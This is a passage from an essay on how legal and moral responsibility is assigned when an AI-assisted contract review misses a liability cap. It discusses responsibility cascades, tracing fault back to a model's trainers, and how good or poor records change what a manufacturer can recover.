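In longer workflows, each party has more others to blame for a failure. SmarterArticles describes a framework in the journal *Digital Society* that uses the term "responsibility cascade" for the gradual loss of moral responsibility across the steps of an agent's work. One agent may plan a purchase, a second find a supplier and a third place the order, and whoever runs each step can blame a mistake on the step before. The framework is conceptual, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

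The metaphor describes people's excuses well but is misleading about responsibility. Thompson's objection to such excuses in organisations also applies here, so someone who saw the mistake and passed it on is still responsible for it. AIhub points out that autonomous systems act faster than the people overseeing them can intervene. When that happens, most of the responsibility belongs to whoever connected the steps without building in a pause.

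### Tracing past the model

So far, the search for causes has stopped at the company that supplied the model. Singhal (2026) argues in *The Conscience Fallacy* that the search should continue to the people whose judgments shaped the model: those who produced its training data, ranked its answers, wrote its guiding principles and set the thresholds for its safeguards.

The argument borrows from the sociologist Bruno Latour, who described a speed bump as an engineer's instruction that keeps working after the engineer has left. Training similarly preserves people's judgments in a model. When companies and lawmakers say a model has "gone rogue", Singhal thinks they are blaming the machine for a situation that people failed to foresee. This reverses Elish's moral crumple zone, because blaming the machine protects the people behind it.

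Continuing to search for the cause of a failure can lead to better repairs. If the model misread the manufacturer's clause because the people who ranked its answers preferred confident summaries, the provider can change the instructions it gives those people. Singhal notes that a flaw in a source like this can reach every copy of a model at once, so one correction could help thousands of customers.

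It is less useful for assigning blame. Singhal concedes that training transforms the judgments that go into it and sometimes produces behaviour that no contributor anticipated. Someone who compared two summaries three years ago could not have foreseen or prevented an error in this contract, so by Matthias's standard that person isn't responsible for it. It would also be very hard to show which of many thousands of rankings caused the error.

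Singhal would hold people accountable according to their knowledge, authority and ability to intervene. By that test, most of the responsibility returns to the model provider, which chose the data, instructed the people who ranked the answers and could have tested the result. Tracing responsibility this way may identify particular managers at the provider, but it rarely gives the manufacturer anyone new to sue.

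### The same contract with good and poor records

Suppose the manufacturer kept good records and received daily copies of the application provider's records. Together, they show that the update arrived 30 working days before the lawyer approved the contract, and that the check for liability caps, which had searched for a figure independently of the model, did not run after the update. The summary on the lawyer's screen wrongly described liability as capped. Someone in IT had entered the 250,000-euro threshold without approval from the legal department.

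If records are poor, the manufacturer has the signed contract, the lawyer's name and the time of the click. The control layer's log shows that the layer correctly let a 90,000-euro contract through. The application provider mentioned only "faster reviews" in its release notes and has deleted its logs from that month.

| | Good records | Poor records |
|---|---|---|
| When the check disappeared | The day of the update | Unknown |
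| What the lawyer saw | A false summary | Unknown |
| Who chose the threshold | A named person in IT | Unknown |
| Who appears to be at fault | Application provider and head of the legal department | The lawyer |
| Recovered without a limit on damages | 200,000 to 240,000 euros | Probably nothing |
| Recovered with a limit of one year's fees | 40,000 euros | Probably nothing |

The good records don't show that one party was solely at fault. The range of 200,000 to 240,000 euros comes from the two ways of calculating the manufacturer's contribution, and the same records support both. They clear the lawyer of most, but not all, of the blame.

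If the records are poor, only the lawyer's part in the loss can be proved. The manufacturer can't show that the application ever checked for liability caps, so it can't show that the provider removed anything. The manufacturer therefore bears the whole 400,000-euro loss.

A limit on damages makes good records worth much less in court. With a limit of one year's fees, the manufacturer can recover at most 40,000 euros, which may not cover the cost of the case. But the records also show which other contracts are at risk. At sixty contracts a day for 30 working days, the manufacturer has about 1,800 to check again. Without the date of the update, it would have to check every contract signed since it started using the product.
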